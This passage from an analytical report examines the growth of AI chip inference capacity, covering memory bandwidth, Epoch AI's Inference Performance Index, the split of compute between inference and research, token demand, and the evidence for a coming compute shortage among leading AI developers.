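| H200s produced by early 2026 | about 2 million |
| Hoppers sold outside China by October 2025 | about 4 million |

If the upper limit of the share, L, is 100%, a curve through the four quarterly shares crosses 50% around the start of November 2024 and takes five to six months to rise from 20% to 80%.

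Those four shares are uncertain because Epoch AI estimated them mainly by converting phrases such as "remaining limited", from reports by the research firm TrendForce, into percentages. The last two rest on TrendForce's September 2024 forecasts, made before the quarters they cover. The 2 million figure is also inferred. An American rule capped H200 exports to China at half of cumulative American sales, and Bloomberg reported that the cap could allow up to 1 million. Reuters separately reported about 700,000 H200s in stock at the start of 2026, which would leave 1.3 million shipped.

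The mix of H100s and H200s has little effect on total bandwidth. Counting all 2 million H200s as H100s would lower the total by 2 million × 1.45 TB/s, or 2.9 million TB/s, which is about 4%.

The reason bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic is less clear. A Blackwell chip has 8 TB/s of bandwidth and 2.53 H100e of arithmetic capacity, or 3.2 TB/s per H100e, compared with 4.8 TB/s per H100e for an H200. The switch from Hopper to Blackwell should therefore have slowed the growth of bandwidth relative to arithmetic. The H200's arrival in 2024 had the opposite effect, and the two trends may also start at different dates. Whatever the reason, the 4.1-fold rate is a poor guide to 2026, when most of Nvidia's shipments were Blackwells.

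### Tokens for one fixed model

In the token model that gave 0.5 to 20 billion output tokens a second for the Blackwell racks, output grew about 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as peak arithmetic, with minimal difference between short and long prompts. Epoch AI reasons that memory bandwidth may determine the growth rate for a while, particularly for long prompts, but that the slower-growing resource must eventually determine it.

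This is more a projection than a measurement. It holds the model, prompt length and software fixed, so output can grow only as fast as the hardware trends it assumes. If arithmetic capacity limits output, and its growth has slowed to 2.6-fold a year, as later data indicate, then token output would also grow about 2.6-fold a year.

### The Inference Performance Index

Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. By this measure, one GB300 can serve as many agent requests as eight H200s. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each request in the index's workload has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new tokens.

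With so much of the text cached, memory size and bandwidth count for more than arithmetic. The index also takes account of how fast chips exchange data and whether they can compute with shorter numbers. A rough comparison using Kimi K2.6 shows where a factor of eight could come from:

| | H200 in an 8-chip server | GB300 in a 72-chip rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic, H100e | 1.0 | 2.53 | 2.5 |
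| Peak 4-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 1,979, if no faster than at 8 bits | 15,000 | 7.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4.8 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| Memory left after loading the model, gigabytes | 79 | 281 | 3.6 |

The last row depends on how many chips share one copy of the model. At 4 bits, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes. Split across eight H200s, it uses 63 gigabytes on each, nearly half the chip's memory, compared with only 7 on each chip when split across 72 GB300s. A 262,000-token cache for this model takes about 9.2 gigabytes, so the remaining memory has room for 8 requests of that length on each H200 and 30 on each GB300.

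Sharing one copy of a model among 72 chips works only if the chips can pass data to each other quickly. With a mixture-of-experts model, each chip in a rack can hold a few experts and process all users' tokens that need them, so each reading of an expert from memory serves many more users. The tokens must then travel between chips at every layer. Nvidia credits the GB300 rack's results partly to this arrangement and partly to software that lets the chips calculate while data are in transit. H200 servers can also spread a model across more chips, but only over a slower network.

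The rack's advantage is smaller, or absent, in some tests. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of benchmark results, lists total throughput for the same models on racks and on eight-chip servers. Dividing by the number of chips gives tokens per second per chip:

| Model | GB200 racks | B200 servers | GB300 racks | B300 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 6,750 | 7,320 | 8,660 | 8,790 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 12,220 | 11,630 | 14,530 | 13,940 |

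The racks are slightly behind on the first model and 4% to 5% ahead on the second. These results don't include the speed each user gets, and an operator who can let users wait can run large batches on a small server. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi K2.5, the racks produced about three times as much output per chip. The index therefore suits large models with long contexts, and would overrate racks for anyone running small models in bulk.

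Epoch AI says the index describes the hardware's potential and ignores how mature the software is and how well a particular model suits the chip. When it checked the index against Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the modelled throughput. The interval of 4.2 to 5.1 covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type makers shipped, but not errors of this kind.

If every chip fell short of its modelled output by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change. If Blackwells reached half their modelled output and older chips reached all of theirs, growth would fall from 4.6-fold to a little under 4-fold, which is still well above 2.6-fold. This assumes that Blackwells already supplied somewhat under half of agent capacity in mid-2025.

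Nvidia advertises much larger gains. The index's eightfold gain per chip is about fivefold per megawatt, based on the power Epoch AI assumes for each server. Nvidia says that a GB300 rack supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s in AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis. It replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve without falling below set speeds. The requests average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the index's context. Speed requirements probably explain much of the gap, because output per chip falls steeply as each user's speed rises, and can fall sooner on older systems.

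### From 3.4-fold to 4.6-fold

The two rates cover different periods and workloads. The 3.4 rate extends a trend that includes the rapid growth before mid-2025, while the 4.6 rate covers one later year, when peak arithmetic grew more slowly. The token model processes each prompt from scratch, which takes a lot of arithmetic, while the index assumes the prompt is cached.

The most important difference between the token model and the index is which chips they cover. The token model assumes every chip is in a Blackwell rack, so it misses the gains from replacing older servers with racks. The index covers the whole delivered stock and includes those gains. In the year to mid-2026, the stock's capacity to serve agent requests grew 4.6-fold while its size in H100e grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100e could serve about 1.8 times as many requests as a year before. By then Blackwell chips supplied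 half of the stock's peak arithmetic but 73% of its agent capacity. Google's TPU v7 supplied about 14% of agent capacity, and all other chips still in the count, including all the Hoppers, supplied the remaining 13%.

The gain from switching to racks will shrink once they make up most of the stock, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions over the next full year are also 3.3 times the previous year's, total capacity will grow about 3.6-fold in that year (1 + 3.3 × (1 − 1/4.6)).

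Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, is a smaller step. In Epoch AI's model, a Rubin GPU has 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300, although Nvidia advertises 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, more than three times the GB300's 15. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on agentic coding. Such a maximum comes from the most favourable conditions on the curve of speed against output, and applying it to the world's fleet would greatly exaggerate growth.

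### More output from the same chips

None of these rates includes better software, which can raise a chip's output years after delivery. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026), which repeats Nvidia's account, reports that improvements to one Nvidia software library made GB200s up to five times as fast in four months on work that needs quick responses. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing, collects tests in which one part of the system changed while the arithmetic stayed the same. More memory bandwidth raised throughput 1.9-fold in one case, and better software raised it 19-fold in another. Both sources picked striking cases, and an operator whose software was already good would gain much less.

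Operators can also assign the stages of inference to different chips. The essay *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes systems that read prompts on one group of GPUs and write answers on another. Each group can then be suited to its task, so the fleet produces more text with the same peak arithmetic and bandwidth.

Smaller models have a larger effect. Kimi K2.6 scores 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, close to GPT-5's score at its launch in August 2025, and probably needs much less hardware per token than GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Peak operations per dollar of chip improve only about 1.5-fold a year. Even for the slowest of those price declines, this leaves a six-fold drop each year to be explained by smaller models, better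 serving methods and lower profit margins.

The combined gain should not be added to the growth of the stock, though it may be all that matters to a user who wants a given task done. Running a smaller model on the same 27,000 GB200 racks can produce far more useful text without increasing the number of racks.

### Research, final training runs and inference

AI developers use their chips for research experiments, final training runs and inference, but they don't publish regular breakdowns. The best evidence concerns OpenAI. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about equally between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024 a larger share went to research and development, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

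OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, so an even split gives about 870,000 for inference. Inference had a smaller share the year before, so OpenAI's inference capacity must have grown faster than its total, which rose 4.5-fold by the power estimate. The calculation assumes that the split for the whole year also held in December.

Microsoft served OpenAI's models to its own customers on additional chips, equal to up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, according to Epoch AI. Counting those chips would raise the inference share from 50% to as much as 60%.

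For Anthropic, Epoch AI says that most computing expenses in 2025 went to research and training. Two rough calculations give an idea of the rest:

- Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of sales through their platforms, which points to about $1 billion of revenue there. Epoch AI takes that as 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference business, and as roughly 10% of its total computing. Dividing one by the other puts inference at 40% to 50%.
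- Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and a $6.8 billion cloud bill. With a gross margin of 40% to 80%, the range Epoch AI uses, serving customers cost $0.9 billion to $2.7 billion, or 13% to 40% of the bill.

The two ranges overlap only at 40%. The first relies on an estimate that already assumes research took the majority, and the second may be too low if the margin excludes the cost of serving free users.

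The evidence for 2026 is mostly indirect. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI, and its quarterly spending on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. When revenue grows faster than spending on computing, inference is usually taking a larger share of that computing, although higher prices or better software could also explain the gap. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* forecasts that inference will take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, but this is a single figure on a trading website and much weaker evidence than the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic.

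Inference and research are also becoming harder to separate. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents in their work, and Epoch AI found that the value of that use, at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Because the chips are running a finished model, this use counts as inference if classified by what the chips do, but as research if classified by purpose.

There is no measured split of the world's AI chips between inference and other uses. The five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If half of that served inference, they used about 3 million H100e for it, or a fifth of the 16 million in service. Other developers and the clouds that run open models would add to this, as would recommendation systems for advertising and social media, which also run trained models for users but produce no text. Converting the entire stock into tokens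 per second therefore gives its potential output, not its actual output, because most of it was used for other things.

### How fast token demand is growing

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products in the spring of 2026. The research newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both counts grew roughly tenfold in a year. Epoch AI's claim that a shortage of computing is near rests mainly on comparing this growth with the 3.4-fold growth in supply.

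Epoch AI first finds ample capacity. It compares the 5 billion with its supply estimates and concludes that the Blackwell racks could serve all of it, at least with short and medium prompts. But the supply estimates count only output, and the 5 billion almost certainly includes input tokens, as Google's count very likely does. Converting it with the same ratios of input to output gives much more headroom:

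| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Capacity, output tokens a second | Worldwide demand, output tokens a second | Capacity ÷ demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 0.56 billion | 36 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 0.19 billion | 31 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.04 billion | 13 |

Much of that headroom is theoretical. Benchmarks suggest that current software achieves about half the modelled output. About two-thirds of the Blackwells delivered by the end of 2025 were in service, and perhaps half of those served inference. Together these three factors cut capacity to about a sixth, which lowers the ratios to about 6, 5 and 2. Other chips would add some capacity, but models larger than Kimi K2.6 would need more of it.

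If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of supply to demand shrinks by a factor of 2.9 each year. A ratio of 6 would fall to 1 in about 20 months, a ratio of 2 in about 8 months, and the unadjusted ratio of 36 in more than three years. Counted from the end of 2025, the shortage could arrive at any time from the second half of 2026 to 2029, depending on the starting ratio.

Epoch AI's other approach extrapolates from heavy users. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about 1 million output tokens each per day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers, about 14 million people, matched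 Meta's or Apple's rate, they would need 0.2 billion to 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper end is eight times what the racks could supply with 128,000-token prompts.

But $300 is a spending limit, and few engineers outside the richest companies have one like it. The upper figure also assumes that Apple's engineers would spend the whole allowance on a much cheaper model. That figure is better read as the demand that could appear if intensive use of coding agents spread to the whole profession.

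The tenfold growth in tokens could mean a much smaller rise in the work the chips do. Many of the tokens came from small models, and agents inflate the count because most of the tokens they send are already in the cache. Koparkar cites OpenRouter data showing that agent work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, and IT-Online reports from the same service that programming grew from 11% of queries to about 50% in 2025. Prices also fell over the same years (GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 at launch), so part of the increase is a response to cheaper tokens, and demand at a constant price grew more slowly.

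### Who is short of computing

Prices and rationing are better evidence of a shortage than token counts. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026 after years of decline, and Anthropic cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Quilici and colleagues write that long agent sessions now dominate inference traffic, and capacity is scarcest for this kind of work.

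These signs are strongest at the companies whose models people most want to use. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the working chips at the end of 2025. Elsewhere, companies that bought their own GPUs during the last shortage report that the chips sit idle at least half the time. The leading developers can therefore be short of chips while others have plenty to spare, and they can relieve some of the shortage by renting, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Epoch AI expects prices to ease the rest, with the largest models going to the most valuable work, such as programming, and other users moving to smaller models.
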